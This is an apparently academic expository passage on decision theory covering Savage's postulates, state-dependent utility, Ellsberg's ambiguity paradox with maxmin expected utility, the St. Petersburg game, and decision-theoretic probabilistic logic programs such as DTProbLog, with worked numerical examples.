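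He then proved that she must be indifferent between any two acts with the same induced distribution, provided they have finitely many possible outcomes. Her ranking of acts therefore yields a ranking of lotteries. The postulates also imply independence and continuity for those lotteries, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument supplies the utilities. A seventh postulate extends the result to acts with infinitely many outcomes. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) states the theorem in the form economists usually give it, in which a person whose preferences satisfy the postulates ranks acts by expected utility, with a unique probability function and a utility function unique up to positive affine transformation.

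The omelette's two states are too few to determine the probabilities. As Gaifman and Liu (2017) explain in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, a ranking of acts over a short list of states usually limits the probabilities without determining them, so the coin tosses are needed too.

Gaifman and Liu also point out that people reason in the opposite direction to the theorem, which derives probabilities from preferences. The cook forms her preferences by thinking about how likely the egg is to be good and how much she minds washing a saucer. The theorem therefore can't help her choose between probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, but it can help her notice that her bets on the egg don't fit what she is about to do with it. Savage wanted the postulates mainly to check his own decisions for consistency and to base complicated decisions on simpler ones.

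### Outcomes that no act could guarantee

Savage compares two outcomes by comparing an act that produces the first in every state with an act that produces the second in every state. The omelette table contains no such *constant acts*, because no outcome appears in both columns. With six outcomes and two states there are 36 possible acts. The cook can perform only three of them, but the theory requires her to rank all 36. One of the other 33 gives her a good six-egg omelette even when the sixth egg is rotten. Thoma gives the more extreme example of an act that brings great happiness even if the apocalypse happens tomorrow.

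One reply is that people often compare things they will never have. Savage also calls outcomes states of the person, so perhaps the cook can replace the miraculous omelette with something she would enjoy just as much, such as breakfast at a café. But she can't replace the apocalypse this way. Gaifman and Liu object to making the cook weigh a miracle on equal terms with her real options, not to ordinary hypothetical choices.

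They also prove that the theory needs far fewer constant acts than Savage assumed. For acts with finitely many outcomes, two are enough, as long as the person prefers one to the other. Suppose the two outcomes are 20 dollars and nothing, with utilities 1 and 0. The cook's preferences among bets for 20 dollars give her probability of a good egg, say 0.9. She then considers getting a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and nothing if it is rotten, which is physically possible. If she likes this as much as an 18% chance of 20 dollars, the omelette's utility is 0.18/0.9, or 0.2. The same method gives the utility of any outcome that has some chance of occurring under some act.

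This largely answers the objection, since real choices never involve infinitely many outcomes. The cook must still rank many acts she can't perform, but we no longer need every outcome to be possible in every state. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) derives expected utility from an even smaller collection of acts, though an outcome's utility is then no longer simply the value of the act that guarantees it. But with only two constant acts, the probabilities and utilities all depend on those acts' two prizes. If 20 dollars is worth more to the cook when the egg is good than when it is rotten, her bets will give the wrong probability, and all the utilities we calculate from it may be wrong too.

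### When an outcome is itself a gamble

Prizes with this defect are common, because what we call an outcome usually leaves much uncertain. Savage describes a man named Jones who can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan, spend it on a convertible, or keep it. How much Jones would value either car is uncertain. The convertible will be worth its fragility only if he gets the long holiday somewhere warm that he hopes for, and he would want neither car if someone in his family fell ill. An outcome in one of Savage's small worlds is therefore an act with uncertain results in the "grand world", which includes everything that matters to a person.

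Bets whose prizes are coarse outcomes can give the wrong probabilities. Suppose the cook thinks, in the grand world, that the sixth egg has a 75% chance of being good, and we offer her bets whose prize is a voucher for a dozen eggs from the shop that sold the egg. The voucher is worth 6 to her on average if the egg is good, because the shop's eggs are then probably fresh, but only 2 if the egg is rotten. Winning nothing is worth 0.

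A bet on the egg's being good is then worth 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 to her. A bet on a set of coin sequences with total probability q tells her nothing about the shop, so it is worth

q × (0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2) = 5q

She is indifferent between the two bets when q is 0.9. Anyone who treats the voucher as a single outcome will conclude that she thinks the egg has a 90% chance of being good. If we split the voucher into "a dozen mostly fresh eggs" and "a dozen mostly rotten eggs", and value each separately, the 75% comes back. In general, for a small world that satisfies the postulates, Savage showed that

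small-world probability of B = P(B) × (average advantage of the better prize given B) / (its average advantage overall)

which here is 0.75 × 6/5.

The cook's choices may not reveal the error. If the voucher and nothing are the only prizes, her preferences in the small world satisfy all of Savage's postulates. The utilities are correct, since the voucher is worth 5 to her on average, and only the probabilities are wrong. Savage called this kind of small world a pseudo-microcosm.

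We could check for the error by offering a second prize. If cash is worth the same to her whatever the egg is like, she will be indifferent at a q of 0.75 when she bets for cash. Given a choice between betting on the egg and betting on a coin event with an 80% chance, she would choose the egg to win the voucher but the coin to win cash. This violates the postulate that the prize should not affect which event she bets on. The check fails if the values of all the prizes vary with the egg in the same proportion. Savage saw that it is enough to find two outcomes whose difference in value doesn't depend on the event. He was confident that this holds for numbers drawn from a lottery drum, because they usually make no difference to anyone's life beyond the lottery. He thought a pseudo-microcosm was unlikely to mislead people in practice, but he could find no general test that didn't require knowledge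 of the grand world.

Describing outcomes more finely removes the error but makes the problem of constant acts worse, because the more an outcome includes, the fewer states it can occur in. Bradley describes a similar conflict in *Decision Problems*. It is easier for each state to determine what an act will lead to when outcomes are coarse, but they must be fine to be equally valuable in every state.

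Jeffrey's theory avoids this conflict because the value of a proposition can depend on what else is true. For example, "I win the voucher because the egg is good" is worth 6, and "I win the voucher because of the coin" is worth 5. An action's value stays the same however we divide up the possibilities, and according to Thoma, Joyce regards this as a major advantage over Savage's theory. The cook still needs to know about the shop to value the coarse propositions correctly. The theory also needs no constant acts. But a ranking that satisfies Jeffrey's conditions doesn't determine a unique probability function, and getting a unique one was the main attraction of Savage's theorem.

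### One ranking, two distributions

Savage's uniqueness result depends on an assumption that his postulates can't guarantee. In *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, Aumann gave the example of a man who loves his wife and must wait while she has an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. He would rather bet 100 dollars on her survival than on a fair coin landing heads, even though he doesn't think survival is more likely, because money would mean very little to him if she died. Savage's experimenter avoided this problem with the brown and white eggs by promising to replace them both, but nobody can make the husband a similar promise.

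The problem is general. Suppose that probabilities p and a utility function u represent someone's ranking of acts. Choose any positive number c(s) for each state s, and let

p′(s) = [p(s)/c(s)] / K, where K = Σ p(s)/c(s)

u′(s, o) = c(s)·u(o)

The new utility of an outcome depends on the state as well as the outcome. When we calculate an act's expected utility, c(s) cancels:

Σ p′(s)·u′(s, A(s)) = (1/K)·Σ p(s)·u(A(s))

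Here A(s) is the outcome of act A in state s. Every act's expected utility is multiplied by the same positive number, so the ranking stays the same.

The cook's preferences in the original table fit a 90% chance that the egg is good. Suppose that, with the same preferences, she ate the other eggs from the sixth egg's box last night. If the sixth egg is rotten, she is probably about to be ill, and breakfast will matter to her only a third as much. We can represent this with c(good) = 3 and c(rotten) = 1. Then p′ is proportional to 0.9/3 for good and 0.1/1 for rotten, which gives probabilities of 75% and 25%.

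| Act | Utilities if good, if rotten | Expected utility with a 90% chance of good | New utilities if good, if rotten | Expected utility with a 75% chance of good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 10, 0 | 9 | 30, 0 | 22.5 |
| Break into saucer | 9, 7 | 8.8 | 27, 7 | 22 |
| Throw away | 7, 8 | 7.1 | 21, 8 | 17.75 |

Each number in the last column is 2.5 times the one in the third. Being ill is also unpleasant in itself, but that lowers every utility in the rotten state by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking. With other values of c, the same preferences fit any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

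We can't learn which description is right by observing more choices, because both imply the same preferences among all acts, including bets. New evidence won't help either, because c(s) still cancels if the cook tests the egg in water and updates both sets of probabilities by Bayes' rule.

Savage's probability is unique only if we assume that each outcome has the same utility in every state. His postulates require a person to rank outcomes the same way in every state, and require that the event she prefers to bet on not depend on the prize, but they don't require her preferences to be equally strong in every state. According to *Local Expected Utility in Infinite Dimensions* (2026), the economist Edi Karni argued in 2017 that the postulates are compatible with state-dependent utility. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) describes belief and utility as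 confounded, since a person may value an act highly either because she thinks a state is likely or because she cares a lot about what happens in it.

This makes no difference to the cook's own breakfast, because she should use the bowl on either description. It matters to anyone who wants to rely on her opinion of the egg. Suppose a second cook had something else for dinner, trusts the first cook's judgement and has the utilities in the original table. She should use the bowl if the first cook really thinks the egg has a 90% chance of being good, but the saucer if the first cook really thinks the chance is 75%, because the saucer then has an expected utility of 8.5 against the bowl's 7.5.

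Savage's remedy was to describe the outcomes better. In one of his examples, a person choosing between a bathing suit and a tennis racket before a picnic prefers the suit, but would prefer the racket if there were no water nearby. Savage answers that outcomes are things like a refreshing swim with friends, not owning a bathing suit. The cook could likewise distinguish an omelette eaten in good health from one eaten while ill. But Savage's theory then requires her to consider eating in good health in the case where last night's eggs have made her ill. Savage accepted this in his reply to Aumann, and was willing to contemplate a wife who dies and is nevertheless restored to her husband in good health. He also said that his discussion of small worlds reflected his awareness of the difficulty, according to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016). Even when no such impossible case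 arises, describing outcomes this way can take a lot of work. Bradley's example in *Decision Problems* is health insurance, where the value of an income during illness depends on help from family and friends, public services and the person's state of mind, among much else.

Another approach keeps state-dependent utility but uses more information about the person's preferences. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, add the preferences a person would have if the states had specified hypothetical probabilities. But *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) objects that the choice of those probabilities is arbitrary and the method doesn't guarantee a unique result. Asking instead for a second ranking, of lotteries whose prizes are combinations of a state and an outcome, does guarantee one. *An expected utility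 theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) proves that if the two rankings agree within each state, they determine the probabilities, leaving aside states in which the person doesn't care what she gets.

Suppose the cook imagines that a coin toss will settle whether the egg is good, and with it whether she will be ill. In that case, she is indifferent between getting a prize if the egg is rotten and having a one-third chance of the same prize if it is good. Since the two states are equally likely, the prize must matter three times as much to her when the egg is good. In her actual situation, she is indifferent when the chance in the good state is only one ninth, so a good egg counts nine times as much as a rotten one in her real choices. How much she cares about the prize in each state accounts for a factor of three, so her beliefs must account for the other factor of three. Her odds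 that the egg is good are therefore three to one, which is a probability of 75%.

The weakness of this approach is that nobody can offer her the second kind of lottery. No coin toss can decide whether the eggs she ate last night were rotten, so we have to rely on what she tells us she would prefer. This gives up Savage's aim of inferring probabilities from choices alone. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, instead stay within Savage's framework. They accept that preferences don't determine the probabilities, and offer an economic reason for selecting one set.

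If we rely on what the cook tells us, it is simpler to ask her how likely she thinks the egg is to be good. Her belief matters to the second cook, who will choose the wrong act if he misreads it, although Savage thought a belief was irrelevant if it made no difference to what a person does. Joyce's theory, as Thoma describes it, starts from two rankings, one of what a person prefers and one of what she thinks more likely, which together determine a unique probability function. On that view, the cook's judgement that a good egg is three times as likely as a rotten one is part of the evidence from the start.

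## Ellsberg's urn and the St. Petersburg game

Under Savage's postulates, we can replace each of the cook's acts with its induced distribution and lose nothing. This replacement fails if a person's preferences don't fit any probabilities for the states, because her acts then have no induced distribution. It also fails if she has exact probabilities but still has reason to prefer one of two acts with the same distribution.

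Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are each black or yellow. The person choosing doesn't know how many are black. She will draw one ball at random and can bet on its colour for a prize of 100 dollars.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
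| Red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Many people choose red over black when offered the top two bets, and the same people choose "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" when offered the bottom two. Both times they pick the bet whose chance of winning they know, 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow".

Suppose such a person has probabilities for the three colours and prefers a higher chance of the prize. Her first choice implies that

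P(red) > P(black)

and her second implies that

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first result. This argument doesn't use the utility of 100 dollars or any attitude to risk. Buchak's risk function can accommodate Allais's choices but not these, because each bet here offers only one prize, and any increasing function of the chances preserves their order.

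Ellsberg gathered his evidence under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", though laboratory experiments later found the same pattern. He cared most about what people did after they saw that their choices conflicted with Savage's postulates. The economist Paul Samuelson said he would obey the postulates. Others, including Savage, kept their choices, some cheerfully and some with regret. Savage had corrected his choices in Allais's example, but he stood by his choices in Ellsberg's when Ellsberg last asked him.

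Ellsberg also tried a version with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather draw from the first urn whichever colour they are betting on. A sample of two red and two black balls from the second urn makes them only a little less reluctant to use it.

All four bets in the table have the same worst and best prizes, so someone who looked only at those would be indifferent within each pair. Pessimism about prizes therefore doesn't explain these choices. Ellsberg argued that people respond to the quality of their information about the chances as well as to the chances themselves. He called poor information of this kind *ambiguity*, which can arise when evidence is scarce, unreliable or conflicting.

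### Having probabilities without maximising expected utility

Allais's and Ellsberg's choices both violate the sure-thing principle, but only Ellsberg's give reason to doubt that the person assigns probabilities to the states. Machina and Schmeidler (1992) made this difference precise in *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*. A person is *probabilistically sophisticated* if she has probabilities for the states, ranks acts only by the distributions those probabilities induce, and prefers any distribution to those it stochastically dominates. She need not rank the distributions by expected utility. Someone who follows Buchak's rule can therefore be probabilistically sophisticated, while someone who makes Ellsberg's choices is not.

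Machina and Schmeidler derived the probabilities from preferences, as Savage had, but with a condition that allows Allais's choices. Take an act that gives a better prize on one event and a worse prize on another, and swap the two prizes to get a second act. If a person prefers the first act to the second, she must still prefer it when we change what both acts give if neither event happens, or use another pair of better and worse prizes. The condition doesn't apply to Allais's gambles, which don't differ by a swap of two prizes, but it does apply to Ellsberg's. Swapping the prizes for red and black turns the bet on red into the bet on black, and turns "red or yellow" into "black or yellow". Only the prize for yellow differs between the two pairs, so a person who prefers the bet on red to the bet on black must also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

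A person who violates this condition may still have probabilities for some events. Ellsberg's chooser would presumably treat a bet on red like a bet on a die landing on 1 or 2. Kopylov's *Subjective Probabilities on “Small” Domains* (2003) derives probabilities only for a limited collection of such events, which we can specify in advance or identify from the person's choices. Of the bets on red and black, only the bet on red then has an induced distribution.

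### The worst of several distributions

The bet on black does have a range of possible distributions. If λ is the probability of black, the urn permits every distribution of the form

P(red) = 1/3, P(black) = λ, P(yellow) = 2/3 − λ

with λ between 0 and 2/3. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, worked out when a person acts as if she values each act by its lowest expected utility over a set of distributions.

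They used a kind of act that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann had introduced in 1963, which assigns each state a lottery instead of a definite outcome. Suppose a fair coin, tossed after the draw, decides whether the person has bet on black or on yellow. This act gives her a 50% chance of the prize if the ball is black, a 50% chance if it is yellow and no chance if it is red. In general, we mix two acts by mixing their lotteries in each state. Anscombe and Aumann applied the independence axiom to these mixtures and obtained unique probabilities, without Savage's assumption that a person can divide the states as finely as she likes.

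The coin also shows why someone who dislikes ambiguity might reject independence. A bet on black or a bet on yellow could each have any chance of winning between 0 and 2/3, depending on the mixture in the urn. But the two chances always add up to 2/3, so if a toss of the coin decides which bet she takes, her chance of winning is half of that, or 1/3, whatever the mixture. She may therefore be indifferent between black and yellow and still prefer the coin toss to either, which independence forbids.

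Gilboa and Schmeidler put two weaker conditions in its place. *Certainty-independence* applies the axiom only when we mix both acts with the same constant act, meaning one that gives the same lottery in every state. A constant act can't hedge anything. *Uncertainty aversion* requires that if a person is indifferent between two acts, she likes a mixture of them at least as well as either. Along with completeness, transitivity, continuity and the condition that an act is at least as good as another if its lottery is at least as good in every state, these hold exactly when she ranks acts by

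V(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of Σ P(s)·u(f(s))

Here u(f(s)) is the expected utility of the lottery that act f gives in state s, and C is a set of distributions. The utilities are unique up to positive affine transformation. Unless she is indifferent between all acts, C is also unique, provided it includes every average and limit of its members.

For the urn, let C contain all the distributions above, and give 100 dollars a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0.

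| Bet | Probability of winning | Range | Value under the maxmin rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | λ | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − λ | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The rule recommends red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", as in Ellsberg's pattern. It can recommend both because different bets can have different worst cases. The bet on black does worst if there are no black balls, and the bet on "red or yellow" does worst if there are sixty black balls.

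A value of 0 for the bet on black is extreme, since it implies that she would prefer a known one-in-a-million chance of the prize. Ellsberg's own, milder rule gives weight ρ to an act's expected utility under the person's best estimate and 1 − ρ to its lowest expected utility over the distributions she considers reasonable. If her best estimate is 1/3 for each colour and ρ is 3/4, the bet on black is worth 1/4 and "red or yellow" is worth 7/12, which still gives Ellsberg's pattern. The maxmin rule gives the same values if λ ranges only from 1/4 to 5/12. So the set C that we infer from someone's choices need not contain every distribution she thinks possible. It may be narrow because she has good evidence or because ambiguity bothers her only a little.

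Laeven and Stadje (2023) point out in *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* that the rule also can't accommodate Allais's choices, because it reduces to expected utility when the probabilities are known. To allow for both Allais's choices and Ellsberg's, they combine a set of distributions with a function that reweights known probabilities, as Buchak's r does.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa, one of Ellsberg's first critics, offered people with Ellsberg's preferences two packages. In the first, a coin toss gives them the bet on red on heads and the bet on "black or yellow" on tails. In the second, they get the bet on black on heads and the bet on "red or yellow" on tails. Both packages give a 50% chance of the prize, because exactly one bet in each wins whatever colour the ball is. Yet these people should seemingly want the first package, because it contains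 the bet they prefer on each side of the coin.

Under the maxmin rule, the two packages are equally good if the coin lands after the draw. The bets on black and on "red or yellow" are worth 0 and 1/3 separately, but together they hedge each other and are worth 1/2. This answer is awkward if the coin lands first, because someone who picked the second package would then hold a single unhedged bet and wish she had picked the first.

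### Turning down free information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that timing problems of this kind make Ellsberg's choices irrational. With the same urn, suppose a person chooses between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" after the draw but before she sees the ball. She can choose at once, or first be told, for free, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, she wins with either bet.

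She now prefers "black or yellow". But if she learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates every distribution in C by Bayes' rule, the probability of red becomes

(1/3) / (1/3 + λ)

which lies between 1/3 and 1. The probability of black lies between 0 and 2/3. The maxmin rule therefore tells her to bet on red, the opposite of what she planned. If she foresees this, she will regard hearing the news as equivalent to taking "red or yellow", which is worth 1/3 to her, whereas choosing at once gets her "black or yellow", which is worth 2/3. If her utility is proportional to money, she would pay up to 33 dollars not to hear it. An expected utility maximiser would never do this, since she can always ignore free information.

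She could resolve to stick to her original plan whatever she hears. But suppose yellow pays nothing unless she pays a fee before the draw. If she has paid, her plan is "black or yellow", and if she hasn't, her plan is red. Once she learns that the ball isn't yellow, the fee no longer affects what she can win. Yet sticking to her plan means betting on black if she paid the fee and on red if she didn't. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to the mistake of letting sunk costs affect a decision. Their test of rationality is whether a person would be embarrassed by her choices once someone had explained them to her, and they think she would be.

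In his reply, *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi accepts the test but expects some people to pass it. He argues that a theory can have any two of three features in full: allowing every attitude to ambiguity, making later choices depend only on what may still happen, and ensuring that people carry out their plans. In a theory that gives up the third, a person would happily hear whether the ball is yellow if she could first commit herself to "black or yellow", so she isn't averse to information as such. Without a way to commit, she has to weigh the value of the news against the value of binding her later self by choosing at once.

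This defends her against the charge of incoherence, much as Buchak defended people who value certainty. It also explains her reluctance, because the news would replace a known 2/3 chance with an unknown one. But the more decisions she makes in sequence, the more often she has to turn down information or commit herself in advance. The case for her preferences is therefore strongest when she makes a single choice on poor evidence.

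A person could avoid some of these difficulties by preferring one act to another only when every distribution in C favours it. The economist Truman Bewley proposed this rule in 1986, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein leave it out of their criticism. But the rule gives her no preference between red and black, since λ may be above or below 1/3. It explains hesitation between the bets but not the firm choices that Ellsberg reported.

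Al-Najjar and Weinstein's own explanation is that people carry over a habit of suspicion from ordinary life, where whoever offers a bet may have rigged it. Someone who suspects that the experimenter put in few black balls has a good reason to avoid the bet on black, and someone who suspects that he put in many has a good reason to avoid "red or yellow". But the same urn can't hold both few and many black balls, so someone with a settled suspicion has a probability for black and should not make both of Ellsberg's choices. The habit may explain why people make both choices, even though it doesn't justify them.

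### Two acts with the same distribution

Now suppose a person has an exact probability for every state. In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, the prize has a utility of 2ⁿ. The probability of that prize is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, and the total is infinite. Because the prizes are defined in terms of utility, the total is infinite even if each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. The game only requires that for every prize there is another with twice the utility.

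Call the prize X, and toss a separate fair coin to define two more gambles.

| Gamble | Separate coin lands heads | Separate coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | X |
| X₁ | 2 | 2X |
| X₂ | 2X | 2 |

X₁ pays 2 with probability 1/2. It pays 4 if the separate coin lands tails and X is 2, which has probability 1/4, and it pays 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. This is exactly the distribution of X, and by symmetry it is also the distribution of X₂. But X₁ and X₂ together always pay 2 + 2X, so

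(X₁ − X) + (X₂ − X) = 2

whatever happens. Two gambles that each have the same distribution as X are together certain to pay 2 more than two copies of X.

The following premises can't all be true of someone who ranks these gambles and the differences between them:

- Gambles with the same distribution are equally good.
- If two gambles are equally good, then their difference is exactly as good as the status quo, which is 0.
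- Indifference is transitive.
- A gamble that is certain to pay 2 is better than the status quo.

By the premise about distributions, X₁ is as good as X, and X is as good as X₂. The differences X₁ − X and X − X₂ are then both as good as 0, and so as good as each other. Their difference, (X₁ − X) − (X − X₂), must therefore also be as good as 0. But this equals X₁ + X₂ − 2X, which is always 2.

A limited version of the game shows where the extra 2 comes from. Y pays the same as X, except that it pays nothing if the first ten tosses all land tails, so its expected utility is 10. If we define Y₁ from Y as we defined X₁ from X, its expected utility is 11. Y has a 1/1,024 chance of paying nothing. In Y₁, half of that chance is replaced by a 1/2,048 chance of winning 2,048, which adds 1 to the expected utility. If we allow a hundred tosses, Y₁'s expected utility is still higher by 1, but the difference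 comes from a much rarer and larger prize. With no limit on the tosses, there is no last prize, and the two distributions are the same.

*When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2006) studies such gambles using the statistician Bruno de Finetti's theory of coherence. In that theory, a person states a price at which she would either buy or sell each gamble, and her prices are coherent if no finite set of trades at those prices guarantees her a loss of at least some fixed amount. The paper extends the theory to gambles with no upper limit and shows that a coherent person then cannot always be indifferent between gambles with the same distribution. Someone who owned X₁ and X₂ and swapped each for X would be certain to end up 2 worse off.

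### Which premise to give up

Seidenfeld and colleagues' result suggests giving up the claim that gambles with the same distribution are equally good. If a person treats the two sides of the separate coin alike, X₁ − X and X₂ − X are each worth 1 to her, so she prefers X₁ to X. She then has to rank acts, because a distribution leaves out how one gamble's prizes line up with another's. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues continued in this direction in *When No Price Is Right* (2022). They keep the assumption that values add up, and represent some preferences lexicographically, ranking gambles on one scale and using further scales only to break ties.

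The drawback is that X₁ is itself a St. Petersburg game, with the separate coin as its first toss. If that coin lands heads, the game ends and pays 2; if tails, the game continues with the original tosses and every prize doubles. So this person prefers one St. Petersburg game to another because it begins with an extra coin, even though the two games have the same rules and odds.

She could instead reject the premise about differences. Since X₁ and X both have infinite expected utility, she might call them equally good and deny that X₁ − X has any definite value. This preserves the ranking of lotteries, but she can no longer judge a swap without knowing what else she holds. She may be willing to swap X₁ for X, or X₂ for X, but she has to refuse to do both.

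If utility has an upper limit, no one has to make this choice, because nobody could offer the prizes the game requires. Gambles with the same distribution then have the same finite expected utility, so the difference between their utilities has an expected value of 0. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that Savage's full theory implies such a limit.

We also have a separate reason to be suspicious of unlimited utilities. Suppose someone has played the St. Petersburg game and is about to learn her prize. Any prize she finds will be finite, so she will then pay to exchange it for a fresh game. But before she looks, the fresh game has the same odds as the one she has played, so paying to exchange them would be pointless. She would therefore do better not to find out what she has won, and might pay to stay ignorant, like the person who didn't want to know whether the ball was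 yellow.

A limit on utility also creates a problem for people who already have nearly everything they could want. Suppose the best conceivable outcome has a utility of 1, the worst has 0, and a person's present life has 0.999. She must then refuse any gamble with more than a 0.1% chance of the worst outcome, however good the prize. If the utilities measure the good of whole populations, she must refuse such a gamble even if it would almost certainly give good lives to any number of additional people.

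## A program that gives each action a distribution over complete worlds

Someone with exact probabilities for a finite list of circumstances avoids the problems of Ellsberg's urn and the St. Petersburg game, but she still has to work out what each action leads to in every circumstance. Savage's cook could do this by hand because her table had only two columns. Some programming languages compute these results from a short list of facts and rules, so we can follow every step from an action to its distribution.

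These languages build on an idea from Taisuke Sato's *A Statistical Learning Method for Logic Programs with Distribution Semantics* (1995). A logic program consists of facts, such as "it rained", and rules, such as "if it rained, the gutter is full". Sato put a probability distribution on the facts alone. Once we know which facts are true, any other statement is true if we can derive it from them using the rules, and false if we can't. The result is a *complete world*, which assigns true or false to every statement in the program's vocabulary. Its probability is the probability of the facts that produce it.

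Sato's first example has two facts and three rules. Suppose the facts are that the sprinkler ran last night and that it rained. The grass is wet if either happened, and the gutter is full if it rained. With Sato's numbers, the probability is 0.2 that neither happened, 0.3 that only the sprinkler ran, 0.4 that it only rained, and 0.1 that both happened. The grass is therefore wet with probability 0.8. The four statements have 16 combinations of true and false, but only four of these worlds are possible. For example, the rules exclude a full gutter without rain.

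The two facts are not independent. The sprinkler ran with probability 0.4 and it rained with probability 0.5, so if they were independent, they would happen together with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1. Sato allowed any joint distribution over the facts. ProbLog, a later language, treats them as independent, so its users give only one probability per fact and can multiply to get the probability of each combination.

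### Adding decisions

*The Independent Choice Logic for modelling multiple agents under uncertainty* (Poole 1997) adds people who make choices. Nature settles some facts with given probabilities, each person settles the facts under her control, and the rules determine the consequences. Poole treats every action as deterministic. If an action's effect seems random, we add a hidden circumstance and assign the probability to that circumstance. In an example from *On the Semantics and Complexity of Probabilistic Logic Programs* (Cozman and Mauá 2017), an attempt to move up succeeds unless there is a disturbance, which has probability 0.1. Savage's remedy of distinguishing more states works the same way.

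Van den Broeck, Thon and colleagues (2010), in *DTProbLog*, extended ProbLog with decisions and utilities. KU Leuven's *Umbrella*, an online demonstration of the language, uses this program:

- It rains with probability 0.3 and is windy with probability 0.5.
- The walker decides whether to take an umbrella and whether to take a raincoat.
- The umbrella breaks if she takes it and there is both rain and wind.
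- She is dry if it doesn't rain, if it rains and she has a raincoat, or if it rains and she has an umbrella that doesn't break.
- Being dry has a utility of 60, taking the umbrella −2, taking the raincoat −20 and breaking the umbrella −40. A world's utility is the sum for everything that is true in it.

Each cell of the table describes the world that an action produces in one of four weather settings, with that world's utility in brackets.

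| Weather | Probability | Take nothing | Umbrella | Raincoat | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and wind | 0.15 | wet (0) | wet, umbrella broken (−42) | dry (40) | dry, umbrella broken (−2) |
| Rain, no wind | 0.15 | wet (0) | dry (58) | dry (40) | dry (38) |
| Wind, no rain | 0.35 | dry (60) | dry (58) | dry (40) | dry (38) |
| Neither | 0.35 | dry (60) | dry (58) | dry (40) | dry (38) |
| Expected utility | | 42 | 43 | 40 | 32 |

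For instance, if she takes only the umbrella and it rains and is windy, we first derive that the umbrella breaks. None of the three ways of being dry applies, so she is wet. Taking only the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.15 × (−42) + 0.85 × 58 = 43, the highest of the four actions.

Because the utilities are added, we can also get this result from the probability of each statement that has a utility. With the umbrella she is dry with probability 0.85 and the umbrella breaks with probability 0.15, so the sum is 60 × 0.85 − 2 − 40 × 0.15 = 43. Adding utilities gives the wrong total if two things are worse together than the sum of their separate utilities. We can fix this by adding a statement such as "wet with a broken umbrella", with its own rule and utility.

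### The same action in another context

Now suppose the probability of wind is 0.8. The chance that the umbrella breaks rises from 0.15 to 0.24, and the expected utility of taking it falls to 0.24 × (−42) + 0.76 × 58 = 34. Taking nothing still gives 42 and is now the best choice. The walker's utilities for complete worlds are the same as before, but taking the umbrella now has a different distribution. If we had assigned a utility directly to "take the umbrella", we would have had to change it when the probability of wind changed.

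If r is the probability of rain and w the probability of wind, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 58 − 100rw, and taking nothing has an expected utility of 60 − 60r. When r is 0.3, the umbrella is better only if w is below about 0.53. If w is above 0.58, taking nothing is better however likely rain is, because the umbrella would break too often on the days she needed it.

These formulas assume that rain and wind are independent. Suppose the overall chance of wind is still 0.5, but the chance of wind when it rains is 0.8. The umbrella then breaks with probability 0.24, and its expected utility is 34 again. We can represent this with one wind fact for rainy days and another for dry days. Kiesel, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2023), in *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, do the same with rain, giving it a probability of 0.1 in spring or summer and 0.6 in the rest of the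 year.

The walker may know only the overall probabilities of rain and wind and have no view about how the two are related. Antonucci and Facchini (2018), in *A Credal Extension of Independent Choice Logic*, propose keeping every distribution that fits the stated probabilities. The chance of rain and wind together could then be anything from 0 to 0.3, so the umbrella's expected utility could be anything from 28 to 58. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule, she should take nothing, which has an expected utility of 42 under every one of these distributions.

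Her best choice also depends on what she can observe before choosing. If she looks outside and sees wind, taking nothing is best, with an expected utility of 42. If she sees no wind, the umbrella is certain to keep her dry, with a utility of 58. A plan that depends on what she sees therefore has an expected utility of 50, which is 7 more than always taking the umbrella.

An action's distribution can also depend on what other people choose. In Poole's example of a penalty kick, a player who kicks to his own right scores with probability 0.9 if the goalkeeper jumps to her own right and 0.2 if she jumps left. If he kicks left, he scores with probability 0.1 if she jumps right and 0.9 if she jumps left. Neither kick has an expected utility until we give her jump a probability. She can make him indifferent by jumping right with probability 7/15, which gives him about a 53% chance of scoring either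 way. But this probability comes from assuming that both players choose their best strategies. A kicker who knows that his goalkeeper usually jumps right should use that knowledge instead.

### Rules that allow more than one world

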